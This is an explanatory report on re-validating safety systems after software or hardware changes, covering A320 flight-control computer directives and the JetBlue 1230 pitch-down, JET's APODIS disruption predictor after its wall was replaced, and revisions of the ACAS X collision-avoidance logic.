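The FAA gave airlines 36 months to upgrade their A320s to L99. A pilots' union asked it to shorten the deadline to 24 months, but the FAA refused, citing the overall risk to the fleet and the supply of parts.

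The improved computers and sensors also made an old emergency procedure unnecessary, but some airlines may have left it in their flight manuals because no one had clearly told them to remove it. EASA ordered its removal for certain aircraft in *Airworthiness Directive 2019-0309* (2019) because a crew could apply the procedure wrongly and lose some control. A temporary instruction written for one version of a protection can therefore become a hazard when the protection is updated.

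### Two findings on the A320neo family in 2019

In July 2019, EASA reported two problems that sound alike but that it said were different. *Airworthiness Directive 2019-0171* (2019) covered the problem on the A321neo, the longer aircraft, and *Airworthiness Directive 2019-0189* (2019) covered the one on the A320neo. FlightGlobal, a trade publication, gave more detail on when the A321neo problem could arise.

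| | A321neo | A320neo |
|---|---|---|
| How engineers found it | Analysis of ELAC standard L102 | Analysis and laboratory tests of the flight control software |
| What could happen | Excessive pitch | Less effective angle-of-attack protection, which could lead to excessive pitch |
| When | Below 100 feet, in a specific landing condition, with the centre of gravity very far back, during an abrupt manoeuvre such as a go-around | In certain flight configurations, combined with specific manoeuvres by the crew |
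| Consequence EASA feared | Reduced control | Higher workload for the crew |
| Interim measure | Limits that kept the centre of gravity further forward | A narrower range for the centre of gravity, and advice on loading |

All four A321neo conditions had to occur together. Airbus told FlightGlobal it had received no reports of the problem from aircraft in service, and EASA said no A320neo had met its condition in operation either. The FAA (2019) adopted the A320neo limits in the United States from 4 September.

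Airbus's engineers found both weaknesses through laboratory testing, without an accident. But airlines were already flying the aircraft, so the tests before certification had missed these combinations. They are easy to miss because ten flap and speed settings, ten centre-of-gravity positions and ten manoeuvres already make 1,000 combinations, and test pilots can fly only a fraction of them.

The interim limits kept airlines from loading the aircraft in a way that made it vulnerable, without changing the software. They were quick to introduce because they needed only a change to the manual, but they relied on every airline calculating the balance correctly and restricted how airlines could load passengers and cargo.

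Airbus expected to have new flight control software for the A321neo in the third quarter of 2020. In its ELAC directives of 2022 and 2026, EASA did not say which standard fixed either problem. In 2022 it barred L102, the standard named in the A321neo finding, from the whole neo family, but for a different reason.

### Wrong airspeed at take-off

Many airlines had parked aircraft for long periods, and reports of disagreeing airspeed readings were increasing. At about this time, simulations showed another weakness in the neo. If two or three of its airspeed probes gave similar wrong speeds, the aircraft could respond badly as the pilot raised the nose for take-off, and its flight path could become unstable. This had not happened in service, according to EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2022-0028* (2022).

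The weakness resembles the one at Perpignan, because comparing sensors does not expose an error they share. EASA first required crews to check airspeed more carefully during the take-off run and to stop if the readings were unreliable. It also required the standby airspeed indicator to be working.

Airbus then developed standard L103+. EASA gave airlines nine months to install it on neos and barred earlier standards L98, L99, L101, L102 and L103. This time, EASA also told airlines when to delete the temporary instructions from their manuals.

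### The JetBlue upset

The next software version, L104, was designed to protect against loss of control in flight, according to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*. In its list of modifications, Airbus described L104 as supporting a programme called "Safety Beyond Standard".

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark, in smooth air and clear weather, when its nose suddenly dropped. The autopilot corrected the pitch after about four to five seconds, according to the BEA's preliminary notice, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa.

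An early report attributed the event to a malfunction of ELAC 2, one of the aircraft's two ELAC units. JetBlue replaced the unit and put the aircraft back into service, according to AirlineGeeks' *A320’s Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025). If the investigation had stopped there, other aircraft would have kept flying with the same software.

Airbus then examined the flight control system's design and concluded that L104 was vulnerable. Its alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), warned that in the worst case the elevator could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. EASA made the software change compulsory the same day in *Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025), and the FAA followed. Airlines had to change the software before flying again, except for up to three flights without passengers to reach a maintenance base.

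Airbus said only that a "significant number" of aircraft were affected, as AirlineGeeks' *A320 Fleet Hit With Emergency Flight-Control Directive* (2025) noted. News reports at the time put the number at about 6,000, roughly half of the A320-family fleet worldwide. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 of the 2,007 aircraft registered in the United States might need the change, at three hours of work each. Technicians uploaded L103+ to each ELAC in turn and checked the part number if the aircraft could load software on board; otherwise, they had to replace both computers.

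### What investigators have established about radiation

Cosmic rays and solar particles can flip a bit in a computer's memory, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Engineers call this a single event upset. It does not damage the computer, which may work perfectly when examined later.

A single flipped bit can greatly change a number. In binary, 3 is 00000011, and changing the fifth digit from the right gives 00010011, which is 19. If a program stored an angle of attack of 3° this way, that flip would make ordinary cruise look like a stall. This example is invented because Airbus has not published which data were involved.

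Airbus has made the strongest claims about radiation. It said in its alert that the investigation had found a vulnerability to solar flares when L104 runs on the ELAC B version of the computer. Earlier software on the same hardware was unaffected, as was all software for another version, ELAC E, so the weakness lay in the combination of hardware and software. In a public statement, Airbus (2025) said that analysis of the event had shown that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". This establishes that radiation could cause such an event, but not that it did so on flight 1230.

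EASA was more cautious about the cause. Its directives list an ELAC malfunction as a "possible contributing factor" and do not mention radiation. In a later notice, EASA wrote that a software update had introduced a "susceptibility" and that the issue had "manifested itself" on the JetBlue flight, but the agency has not publicly endorsed a particular physical cause.

The NTSB, which leads the investigation, has made the fewest claims about the cause. Its account, reproduced by the independent website NTSB Reports (2025), cites Airbus's preliminary assessment that ELAC software design was a possible contributing factor, but does not mention radiation. The investigation was still open in August 2026, and the NTSB does not appear to have published a final report since.

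According to the BEA's notice, the pitch-down probably occurred while control was switching from one ELAC to the other. The switchover and solar radiation could both explain it, because data corrupted by radiation in one computer could have triggered the switchover. Some commentators nevertheless treat them as rival explanations, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*.

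Three passengers allege in a lawsuit that JetBlue knew of a recurring autopilot glitch involving the ELACs, according to AirlineGeeks. The allegation is unproven, but if the same aircraft had repeatedly pitched without a command, a chance particle strike would be a less convincing explanation.

The evidence that L104 introduced a weakness is fairly good, since Airbus and EASA agree that it did and Airbus found the older standards unaffected. The evidence that radiation triggered the fault on this flight is weaker, but withdrawing L104 was still reasonable because airlines could remove the software that made the fault possible without knowing what had triggered it.

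### Why ordinary tests can miss corrupted data

A functional test checks whether software responds correctly to the data it receives. To test a new stall protection, pilots and engineers might approach the limit hundreds of times in flight and confirm that the nose drops when it should. The protection can pass all these tests and still move the elevator dangerously when one stored number changes.

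Flight testing is unlikely to expose such a fault by chance. Suppose radiation causes a harmful upset once in 10 million flight hours. A test programme of 2,000 hours would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of encountering it. A fleet of 6,000 aircraft flying eight hours a day accumulates 48,000 hours daily, so it would have one about every seven months:

10,000,000 ÷ (6,000 × 8) ≈ 208 days

Designers have several defences against this. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes how redundant computers can calculate the same result separately and outvote one with corrupted data. Many airliners also have error-correcting memory, but this does not protect numbers held inside the processor. Radiation-hardened chips are bigger, heavier and slower, so airliners generally don't use them.

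Software can add a further check. Daniels, a software safety engineer, worked on the landing gear system of the Airbus A380, which kept three copies of every critical value, one with all its bits inverted. If a bit flip corrupted one copy, the software could detect the difference and restore the value from the others. The inverted copy also helps detect a fault that sets a whole block of memory to zero, because it would no longer be the inverse of the other copies.

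Daniels, who had no access to the design, guesses that L104 added functions that the other computer did not cross-check, and that it lacked protections such as triple copies. His example still shows why a software update can make old hardware vulnerable. If the new version uses a number that the old one did not, and no one adds it to the list of critical data, that number may be unprotected.

Engineers can test for this with fault injection, which means deliberately flipping bits while the software runs. If a new function stores 200 critical numbers of 32 bits each, there are 6,400 possible single flips, and trying each one in 50 flight conditions takes 320,000 runs. At one second per run, a computer could finish in less than four days. Numbers inside the processor are harder to cover because they change constantly, so engineers can also expose the hardware to a particle beam.

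A run should pass only if the elevator stays within safe limits from the moment of the flip until the system has recovered. Detecting the error and handing over to the other unit is not enough, because the aircraft could pitch sharply during the handover. If the BEA's suspicion is correct, the handover is the part of the JetBlue event that most needs testing.

The effects of radiation were already known, and Daniels cites guidance on them from the FAA in 2016 and EASA in 2018. He finds it surprising that an upset followed so soon after the software's release, and infers that bit flips are fairly common and that most aircraft systems tolerate them. This is plausible, but it assumes that radiation caused the upset.

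### When it is safe to go back

Airlines had already flown with L103+ and regulators had already approved it, so Airbus could remove the vulnerability by returning to that older version (a rollback) without first writing and testing new code. New code written in a hurry could have introduced another fault.

But the old version has to suit the aircraft as it is now. For the neo, EASA had barred five earlier standards because they could let wrong airspeed readings destabilise the take-off. L103+ was the only earlier ELAC B standard it still allowed. On aircraft with the original engines, the rules on blocked sensors still required L99 or later.

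If Airbus had discovered the L104 problem before it developed L103+, the choice would have been much harder. Airlines could have gone back to L103 and restored the take-off checks in their manuals, or grounded their aircraft. Going back to L103 would have removed a fault that could move the elevator without warning and brought back one that crews could watch for, but crews would have had to notice bad airspeed readings in time.

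The risk also depended on the aircraft. Airbus's list covered all neos with L104 on ELAC B hardware. It included aircraft with older engine types only if they had sharklets (upturned wingtips) or a load alleviation function, which moves control surfaces to reduce wing bending. Airbus did not explain why in the alert. The feared outcome was structural overload, so the same elevator movement may have been more dangerous on those airframes.

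A rollback also changes what the crew needs to know, because a flight manual written for L104 may describe functions that L103+ lacks. Airbus promised revised flight documentation when it issued the alert. EASA replaced the emergency directive on 22 July 2026, almost eight months after the rollback. The new directive, *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), specified the required manual changes and gave airlines seven days from that date to make them.

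The new directive keeps the ban on L104 for the affected aircraft and leaves the earlier ELAC directives in force. It also lets airlines install a later ELAC if Airbus has approved it for the aircraft and it is not one of the affected units. EASA did not name a successor to L104 in the directive. Until an aircraft receives a successor, it flies without the extra protection against loss of control that L104 was meant to provide.

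## The JET fusion machine: a learned warning system after the wall was replaced

In the aircraft cases, engineers chose the warning thresholds. At the Joint European Torus (JET), a fusion experiment at Culham in England, a program called APODIS predicted sudden collapses known as disruptions. It had learned when to warn from recordings of earlier experiments, all run when the machine had a carbon wall. JET then replaced the carbon with metal and kept running APODIS without retraining it. APODIS detected 98 percent of disruptions in the first metal-wall campaigns, but only 85 percent about two years later.

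### Tokamaks and disruptions

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost their electrons. At more than 100 million kelvin, light nuclei can fuse and release energy. In each experiment, or discharge, a current of millions of amperes flows through the plasma.

In a disruption, the magnetic fields suddenly stop confining the plasma. Most of the plasma's heat escapes in about a millisecond (the thermal quench), and the current then dies away over a few to hundreds of milliseconds (the current quench). The heat can melt the wall, and the collapsing current puts large forces on the vessel. In ITER, a much larger tokamak under construction in France, these forces could exceed the weight of an Airbus A380, according to *Disruption prediction with artificial intelligence techniques in tokamak plasmas* (Vega, Murari and colleagues,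 2022).

JET could limit the damage with massive gas injection. A fast valve releases gas into the vessel, which makes the plasma radiate its energy over the whole wall instead of onto a few tiles. The response is automatic, but the electronics, the valve and the gas all take time. *Overview of real-time disruption prediction in JET*, by Vega, Murari and colleagues, puts the minimum delay at about 30 milliseconds (ms), so a correct alarm 20 ms before a disruption comes too late to help. False alarms are also a problem, because mitigation ends the experiment and may itself damage the machine.

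### What the metal wall changed

The new wall had beryllium tiles in the main chamber and tungsten in the divertor, the part of the vessel that takes the plasma's exhaust. JET's team chose these materials to match those planned for ITER. The new wall exchanged gas with the plasma differently than the old one had, so the operators had to adjust how they controlled the plasma's density. Tungsten also got into the plasma and radiated heat away from its core.

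Disruptions became more common after the wall was replaced. *The Impact of the ITER-Like Wall at JET on Disruptions* (de Vries, Arnoux and colleagues, 2014) found that 8.6 percent of about 2,300 discharges disrupted unintentionally, compared with 3.4 percent just before the change. A later survey, *The influence of an ITER-like wall on disruptions at JET*, put the new rate at 10 percent and attributed the rise mainly to radiation from the core.

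Disruptions also became more damaging. With the old wall, the first burst of heat knocked carbon into the plasma, and the carbon radiated much of the remaining energy. The metal wall did not provide this accidental protection. The share of energy radiated fell from 50–100 percent to less than 50 percent on average, according to *Impact and mitigation of disruptions with the ITER-like wall in JET*. In two similar disruptions that de Vries and colleagues compared, the hottest part of the upper wall warmed by about 210°C with carbon and 450°C with metal. The current also took longer to die away, so the forces pushed on the vessel for longer.

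The build-up to a disruption could also change. In the same pair, the plasma lost its good confinement 150–200 ms before the disruption with the carbon wall, but 1.1 seconds before it with the metal wall. The new wall made timely warnings more valuable, but it also made recordings from the carbon wall less relevant for training a system to give them.

### How APODIS decides

APODIS, the Advanced Predictor of Disruptions, uses seven signals:

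- plasma current
- the strength of a magnetic disturbance called a locked mode
- heating power
- internal inductance, which reflects how the current is distributed
- density
- the rate of change of stored energy
- radiated power

Every 32 ms, it calculates the average of each signal and a measure of its fluctuation, which gives 14 numbers. Three classifiers process the three latest sets, covering 96 ms in all. Each is a support vector machine, an algorithm that learns a boundary between two groups of examples, here safe and disruptive plasmas. A fourth classifier combines their outputs:

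alarm if B₀ + B₁D₁ + B₂D₂ + B₃D₃ > 0

D₁ to D₃ measure how far the plasma is on the disruptive side of each boundary, and training sets the constants B₀ to B₃. The alarm therefore depends on 42 numbers, 14 from each of the three sets, so engineers cannot check it by comparing one number with a measured limit, as they can with a stick shaker.

Vega, Dormido-Canto and colleagues (2012), in *Results of the JET Real-Time Disruption Predictor in the ITER-Like Wall Campaigns*, trained 7,500 candidate predictors on carbon-wall data, each using the same 125 disruptions and 100 randomly chosen safe discharges. In a test on later carbon-wall campaigns, 213 of 228 disruptions (93.4 percent) were detected, with an average warning time of 156 ms, and 5.1 percent of safe discharges triggered false alarms.

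### The first metal-wall campaigns

APODIS ran on 991 discharges between August 2011 and July 2012. Excluding 35 deliberate disruptions, it detected 300 of 305 disruptions (98.4 percent) and gave false alarms in 6 of 651 safe discharges (0.9 percent). The average warning time was 426 ms. All three figures were better than in the carbon-wall test.

Vega and colleagues credit the predictor's ability to generalise. Slower build-ups may also have helped, though the only evidence is one pair of discharges. Almost a third of the discharges in the sample disrupted, compared with 8.6 percent in the wider survey, so its safe discharges may not have been typical.

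Warning times ranged from 1 ms to 10.3 seconds. Without the longest one, the average would fall to about 393 ms. Neither average measures how many alarms came in time, and the paper gives two different figures for that. It reports that APODIS had recognised 90 percent of disruptions by the 30 ms deadline, but also that only 13 alarms came later, which would mean it recognised 287 of 305 disruptions, or 94 percent, in time. JET's older trigger, a threshold on one magnetic signal, recognised almost 80 percent.

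The five missed disruptions developed too quickly for the 32 ms windows. If a warning sign appears just after one window closes, the system may not make its next decision for almost 32 ms, which is longer than the mitigation system needs to act. A version that updated every millisecond detected all five when the researchers replayed the recordings.

During these campaigns, JET recorded APODIS's alarms but did not use them to trigger any response. This made false alarms easier to identify, because a gas injection would have ended the discharge and hidden whether the plasma could have survived. But it also left the full sequence from alarm to gas injection untested. JET was using other warning signs to trigger gas injection automatically for the first time, and de Vries and colleagues report that the gas always arrived after the thermal quench, though it could still reduce the damage from the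 current quench.

### Why a detection rate needs a deadline

In an invented set of 100 disruptions, a predictor flags 95, but 15 of the alarms come less than 30 ms before the disruption, too late for the machine to act. That leaves 20 disruptions unmitigated, rather than the five that the 95 percent detection rate suggests. A second predictor that flags 88, three of them too late, would protect the machine in 85 cases despite its lower detection rate.

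*Overview of disruption prediction at JET during the ILW experimental campaigns* (Murari, 2015) compared the original APODIS with a predictor trained on the first metal-wall campaigns. The test covered 390 unintentional disruptions between July 2013 and October 2014. The counts here are calculated from the published percentages.

| Result | Trained on carbon-wall data | Trained on metal-wall data |
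|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 57 | 36 |
| Alarm less than 10 ms before | 10 | 41 |
| Alarm between 10 ms and 1.5 s before | 310 | 297 |
| Alarm more than 1.5 s before | 13 | 16 |
| False alarms, share of safe discharges | 2.5% | 2.1% |

The new predictor detected 354 disruptions, 21 more than the old one, but many more of its alarms were late. It gave at least 10 ms of warning in 313 cases, compared with 323 for the old one. The drop from 323 to 313 could easily be due to chance, but the increase in late alarms is much too large for chance to explain. Retraining raised the detection rate without clearly protecting the machine better.

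The 10 ms limit is also generous. A 30 ms deadline might leave both predictors with fewer usable alarms and could change their ranking. Murari counted alarms more than 1.5 seconds before a disruption as premature. Such alarms leave plenty of time to act but may be unrelated to the disruption that follows.

In these campaigns, APODIS raised no alarm for 14.6 percent of disruptions, up from 1.6 percent earlier, even though JET still had the metal wall. *Adaptive Learning for Disruption Prediction in Non-Stationary Conditions* attributes such declines in performance to rapid changes in experimental programmes. Good performance in the first year after a modification is therefore weak evidence about later years, when operators may be running quite different plasmas.

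The predictor's structure may matter less than its data. *Disruption Prediction on JET During the ILW Experimental Campaigns* (Murari, 2016) later compared two predictors trained on metal-wall discharges and found that a simpler, one-layer design did slightly better than the APODIS structure.

### When does a disruption begin?

A lead time also depends on which event the analyst marks as the onset. As with the G650's stall, the evidence for that event has to be independent of the alarm.

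Suppose that 10 of the 80 timely alarms in the invented set came between 30 and 50 ms before the current began to collapse. If the analyst instead measures warning time to the thermal quench, and the quench started 20 ms earlier, those 10 alarms become late. Only 70 timely alarms remain, although the predictor and the recordings are the same.

The gap can be much larger than 20 ms. In one metal-wall discharge that de Vries and colleagues describe, a thermal quench occurred at 23.845 seconds. It flushed tungsten out of the core, and the plasma partly recovered. A second thermal quench followed at 24.898 seconds. For a hypothetical alarm at 24.000 seconds, the two possible lead times are:

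measured to the first quench = 23.845 − 24.000 = −0.155 s

measured to the second quench = 24.898 − 24.000 = 0.898 s

Depending on which quench counts as the onset, the alarm is either too late or almost a second early. The first quench is the right onset if the protection has to limit the initial burst of heat. The second quench may be more useful if the system is only meant to soften the final loss of current.

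The number of false alarms also depends on which events count as hazards. Four of the six false alarms in the first metal-wall campaigns came in discharges with minor disruptions, in which the temperature dropped but the plasma recovered. If these minor disruptions count as hazards, only two false alarms remain. One came from a faulty density signal, and the other occurred as the current reached the level at which APODIS switches on.

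If an analyst labels only the last 100 ms before each disruption as dangerous, but the trouble builds up over a second, the predictor learns to treat the first 900 ms as safe. This could cause late alarms like those of the retrained predictor, though the published results do not establish why those alarms were late.

An alarm that waits for certainty can also come too late. Vega and colleagues used APODIS to estimate the point of no return, after which a disruption is unavoidable, in 191 carbon-wall disruptions. The time left after that point followed an exponential distribution with a rate of 4.17 per second, so:

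chance that 30 ms or less remains = 1 − e^(−4.17 × 0.03) ≈ 12 percent

In about one disruption in eight, the system would therefore have to act while the plasma could still be saved, which would cause some false alarms.

### Learning again from a few disruptions

Retraining the warning system for a new wall requires new data, which arrive one disruption at a time, and each disruption may damage the machine. ITER's operators cannot wait for hundreds of disruptions to collect that data.

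Dormido-Canto, Vega and colleagues (2013), in *Development of an efficient real-time disruption predictor from scratch on JET*, replayed the first metal-wall campaigns in chronological order, as if no earlier data existed. Their set contained 201 disruptions and 1,036 safe discharges. With this imbalance, a classifier can score well by rarely giving an alarm. The researchers therefore tried training on equal numbers of each, and then a mixture of balanced and unbalanced training. In the mixture, once the predictor had learned from 42 disruptions, they kept the number of safe examples at 42 and added each new disruption.

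The next table shows the results after the predictors had stabilized. It also includes a predictor, described by Vega and colleagues, that attaches a probability to each prediction.

| Training method | Disruptions needed first | Detected | False alarms | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All safe discharges so far | 24 | 86.0% | 1.4% | Not reported |
| Equal numbers of each kind | 42 | 87.6% | 1.8% | Not reported |
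| Mixed method, retrained after every disruption | 42 | 93.0% | 3.1% | Not reported |
| Mixed method, retrained only after a miss | 42 | 93.8% | 2.8% | Not reported |
| Probabilistic predictor, retrained after a miss | 1 | 94% | 4.2% | 654 ms |

Retraining only after a miss worked about as well as retraining after every disruption, and it required just 10 retrainings. But this rule counts an alarm 1 ms before a disruption as a success, so alarms could come later and later without triggering retraining. A simple fix is to count every alarm after the deadline as a miss.

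None of these predictors matched the detection rate of the old APODIS in roughly the same campaigns, although the sets of discharges differed. Old data can remain useful after a change, and discarding them can lower the detection rate.

Starting with very few examples can also produce many false alarms. In a conference abstract, Vega described a predictor that began with one disruptive and two safe discharges. It detected 97.3 percent of disruptions, with an average warning time of 59 ms, but gave false alarms in 19.7 percent of safe discharges. A version trained on 40 percent of the available discharges detected 98.2 percent of disruptions, but its average warning time was only 17 ms, which would be too short for JET's gas injection.

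More recent methods appear to do better. The 2022 review by Vega and colleagues describes a large group of predictors, each trained on slightly different data, that make a combined decision. The group started with one disruptive and four safe discharges. In a test on thousands of discharges from the early metal-wall period, it detected more than 99 percent of disruptions with less than 1 percent false alarms. Some of the recent methods also reduce the influence of old examples that no longer apply.

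Researchers have also tried to predict how much time remains before a disruption, so that the control system can choose between a gentle correction and an emergency shutdown. *A control oriented strategy of disruption prediction* applies such adaptive methods to thousands of JET experiments with different hydrogen fuels, including deuterium-tritium mixtures.

How researchers divide the data also matters. Vega and colleagues reported that a time-to-disruption predictor trained on a random 60 percent of the first metal-wall discharges detected every disruption in the rest. A random split puts discharges from the same weeks into both training and testing, so it shows how the predictor handles discharges similar to those it was trained on. A chronological test, which uses later discharges, is closer to what operators face after a change.

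### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Engineers use the term input shift when an altered machine produces signals unlike those in the training data. The metal wall allowed higher densities and changed how the plasma radiated, which affected two of the signals APODIS uses, density and radiated power. Training data supports a learned boundary well only near the training examples. Further away, the boundary's position depends largely on the mathematics of the classifier.

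The simplest check compares each signal with its training data:

distance = |new value − training average| ÷ training standard deviation

If the density averaged 5 units in training with a standard deviation of 1, a new value of 9 is four standard deviations away and should trigger a warning. But checking signals one at a time can miss unusual combinations. For example, if high density always came with strong radiation under the old wall, a plasma with high density and weak radiation would be new, even if each value was familiar on its own.

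An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct its inputs, can catch such combinations because it usually reconstructs unfamiliar inputs badly. Engineers can also train a classifier to tell discharges before the modification from those after it. If it succeeds on discharges left out of its training, the inputs have shifted.

None of these checks can prove that the warning still works. Suppose a pattern that used to appear 200 ms before a disruption now appears 20 ms before it. The input check passes because the pattern is familiar. The predictor detects it as reliably as before, but the alarm misses a 30 ms deadline.

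A strict input check might have caused the opposite error by switching APODIS off during its most successful campaigns. Vega and colleagues describe the metal-wall discharges as "quite different" from those used in training, yet APODIS detected 98 percent of the disruptions.

An input check helps decide when to look more closely, but validation requires disruptions from the altered machine, with their onsets marked and their lead times measured. If all n independent disruptions in a sample get timely alarms, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. Showing that the failure rate is below 5 percent therefore takes about 60 disruptions with no missed or late alarms, more than the 42 that the mixed method needed for training.

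### Other machines and learned controllers

Moving a predictor to another tokamak changes the machine's size, sensors and plasmas all at once. Traditional predictors have proved difficult to transfer, although Vega and colleagues report that researchers have successfully moved adaptive ones between devices. A predictor based on anomaly detection can start from examples of normal plasmas, which helps on a machine with few recorded disruptions. *Cross-Tokamak Deployment Study of Plasma Disruption Predictors Based on Convolutional Autoencoder* (2023) and *Adaptive Anomaly Detection Disruption Prediction Starting from First Discharge on Tokamak* (2024) both take this approach. However, such a predictor may also flag a harmless new type of experiment as abnormal.

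At a conference in May 2026, Arranz (2026) presented a version of APODIS that ran on ITER's real-time software and met the strict timing requirements. This version was trained and tested on JET data, so the result shows that the software is fast enough but cannot validate its alarms for ITER's plasmas.

Adding a learned plasma controller would change the system again, even on the same machine. The controller might hold the density or current steady until it could no longer do so, hiding the early signs the predictor relies on. Replaying old recordings cannot test this, because they contain the old controller's actions. Neither the JET tests described here nor the ITER software test included a learned controller. Engineers could start by running the new controller at low plasma current, where disruptions do less harm, while recording the predictor's alarms and measuring their lead times.

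## ACAS X: re-checking collision avoidance after its logic or networks change

The developers of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, can run each new version through millions of simulated encounters, whereas JET's researchers could test a retrained predictor only on disruptions that had already happened. They can also run the old version of ACAS X through the same encounters to find those in which the change led to a worse outcome.

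Collision avoidance is the last protection against a mid-air collision, after flight planning and air traffic control, and it mostly acts in the final minute. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which is now required on large airliners. TCAS extends both aircraft's paths in straight lines and applies a large set of hand-written rules. The rules interact, so even a small edit can change the collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict. TCAS version 7.1 contained only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013, *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable*).

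ACAS X replaces the rules used in TCAS with a table of numbers that a computer optimises. ACAS Xa, the version designed to replace TCAS, tells pilots to climb, descend or level off. ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, can also advise turns.

The usual measure of failure is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The pilot has to carry out the advice, so the warning must come early enough. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, simulate a pilot who responds after five seconds, then accelerates upwards at a quarter of g until the aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. From level flight, the time needed to gain 100 feet is

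5 s delay + 3.1 s accelerating + 2.4 s climbing = 10.5 s

If the other aircraft stays level at the same height, an advisory issued after this point cannot prevent a near-collision. Advisories typically come 20 to 40 seconds before a potential collision.

### How ACAS X calculates its advice

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) points out that sensors are noisy and pilots vary in their behaviour. The same advice can therefore lead to different outcomes. The developers represent this with a Markov decision process, a model in which the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and the action taken.

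For vertical advice, the state consists of the difference in height between the two aircraft, their vertical speeds, the previous advisory and the time until they are close horizontally. The model gives the probability of each possible next state, allowing for sudden movements by the other aircraft (the intruder) and for pilots who respond slowly. The developers assign a large penalty to a collision and smaller penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

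A computer works backwards from the moment the aircraft meet, a method called dynamic programming. The costs at that moment are known. For each earlier state, the computer calculates

cost of an advisory = its immediate cost + average of the lowest costs in the possible next states

ACAS X stores a cost for every combination of state and advisory. In flight, it estimates the current state as a set of weighted possibilities, averages their stored costs for each advisory and picks the advisory with the lowest average.

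No one sets an alert threshold directly, because it follows from the costs. Zou, Alexander and McDermid (2016), in *On the Validation of a UAV Collision Avoidance System Developed by Model-Based*, give a simplified example in which a collision costs 10,000, moving up or down costs 100, and staying level earns a reward of 50. Moving therefore costs 150 more than staying level. At the last step before the aircraft meet, it is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of a collision by more than

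150 ÷ 10,000 = 1.5 percentage points

The optimal table's choices can look odd. If a collision is imminent and neither climbing nor descending would prevent it, the table gives no advice, because an advisory would add a penalty without any benefit. If the aircraft are at almost the same height but still far apart, it can be better to wait until it is clear which will end up higher.

### Why a small change can alter distant advice

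Each cost in the table depends on costs at later moments, so a change made for one situation also affects the costs of situations that lead to it. In a hypothetical encounter, two aircraft are at nearly the same height and 30 seconds from passing each other. ACAS X can advise a climb now or wait.

An advisory costs 100 whenever it comes. If it comes now, there is a 20 percent chance that the intruder also climbs and ACAS X has to reverse its advice. Waiting avoids a reversal and has a 10 percent chance of making the advisory unnecessary, but it raises the chance of a collision by 0.3 percentage points. With a collision again costing 10,000:

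climb now = 100 + 0.2 × reversal cost

wait = 0.9 × 100 + 0.003 × 10,000 = 120

If the penalty for a reversal is 50, climbing now carries a penalty of 110 and ACAS X advises it. If a developer raises the reversal penalty to 150 to reduce reversals late in an encounter, the penalty for climbing now rises to 130, so ACAS X waits and issues its first advisory later.

Changing the model can have the same effect. If the reversal cost stays at 50 but the intruder's modeled chance of climbing is 50 percent, the cost of an immediate climb rises to 125, and ACAS X again waits.

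Tracing poor advice back to the model is also difficult. Zou and colleagues note that the link is indirect, so developers may struggle to see which cost or probability to change. Developers therefore have to repeat all the tests after each change, including those for encounters they did not mean to affect.

### Nine versions in fifteen months

Holland and colleagues describe how a team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory produced nine versions of the ACAS Xa logic in fifteen months. After each change, the team simulated ACAS X and TCAS on identical encounters, using the same standard models of sensor noise and pilot response.

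To measure collision risk, the team generated millions of encounters from a statistical model based on nine months of US radar data. Such a model draws the starting positions and speeds of two aircraft, then their later movements. It preserves relationships in the data, such as that aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster. To measure unnecessary alerts, they replayed more than 100,000 real encounters that had set off TCAS around busy airports.

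The next table compares the first and last versions with TCAS.

| Measure | First version | Ninth version |
|---|---|---|
| Near-collisions | Substantially fewer | 59% fewer |
| All alerts | Fewer | 50% or 59% fewer (the paper gives both) |
| Alerts to climb or descend | More | 28% fewer |
| Reversals of advice | Nearly five times as many | 65% or 68% fewer (the paper gives both) |
| Advice to cross the other aircraft's altitude | 54% more | 53% fewer |
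| Advice to climb or descend faster | Not reported | 6% more |

All nine versions were much safer than TCAS by the collision measure. If the team had tested nothing else, it could have accepted the first version, which in one encounter reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still did not resolve the conflict. The team increased the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite.

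The last row of the table shows a side effect of another change. The team had increased the penalty for advice that differed sharply from what the pilot was already doing, so ACAS X tended to start with mild advice and strengthen it if necessary.

The collision measure is a risk ratio, the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it. TCAS scored 3.60 percent and ACAS X 1.48 percent. The team also separated induced near-collisions, which happened only because the system intervened, from those that would have happened anyway. Induced near-collisions made up 0.81 of ACAS X's 1.48 percentage points, more than half of its remaining risk but still only half the induced risk of TCAS.

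The size of the safety gain from ACAS X depends on which simulated encounters are used, so a single percentage would be misleading. For a later version of ACAS Xa, Lee and colleagues cite results from three sets of encounters, in which the probability of a near-collision was about 17, 20 and 54 percent lower than with TCAS.

Flight tests also found problems. According to Katz and colleagues, test crews flew 279 scripted encounters during ACAS Xa's development, and the developers used the data to correct both the system and their simulations. Nine months of airline-type operations then showed that the tracking software needed changes, as did the logic for traffic alerts, which only draw attention to nearby aircraft.

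### Searching for failures

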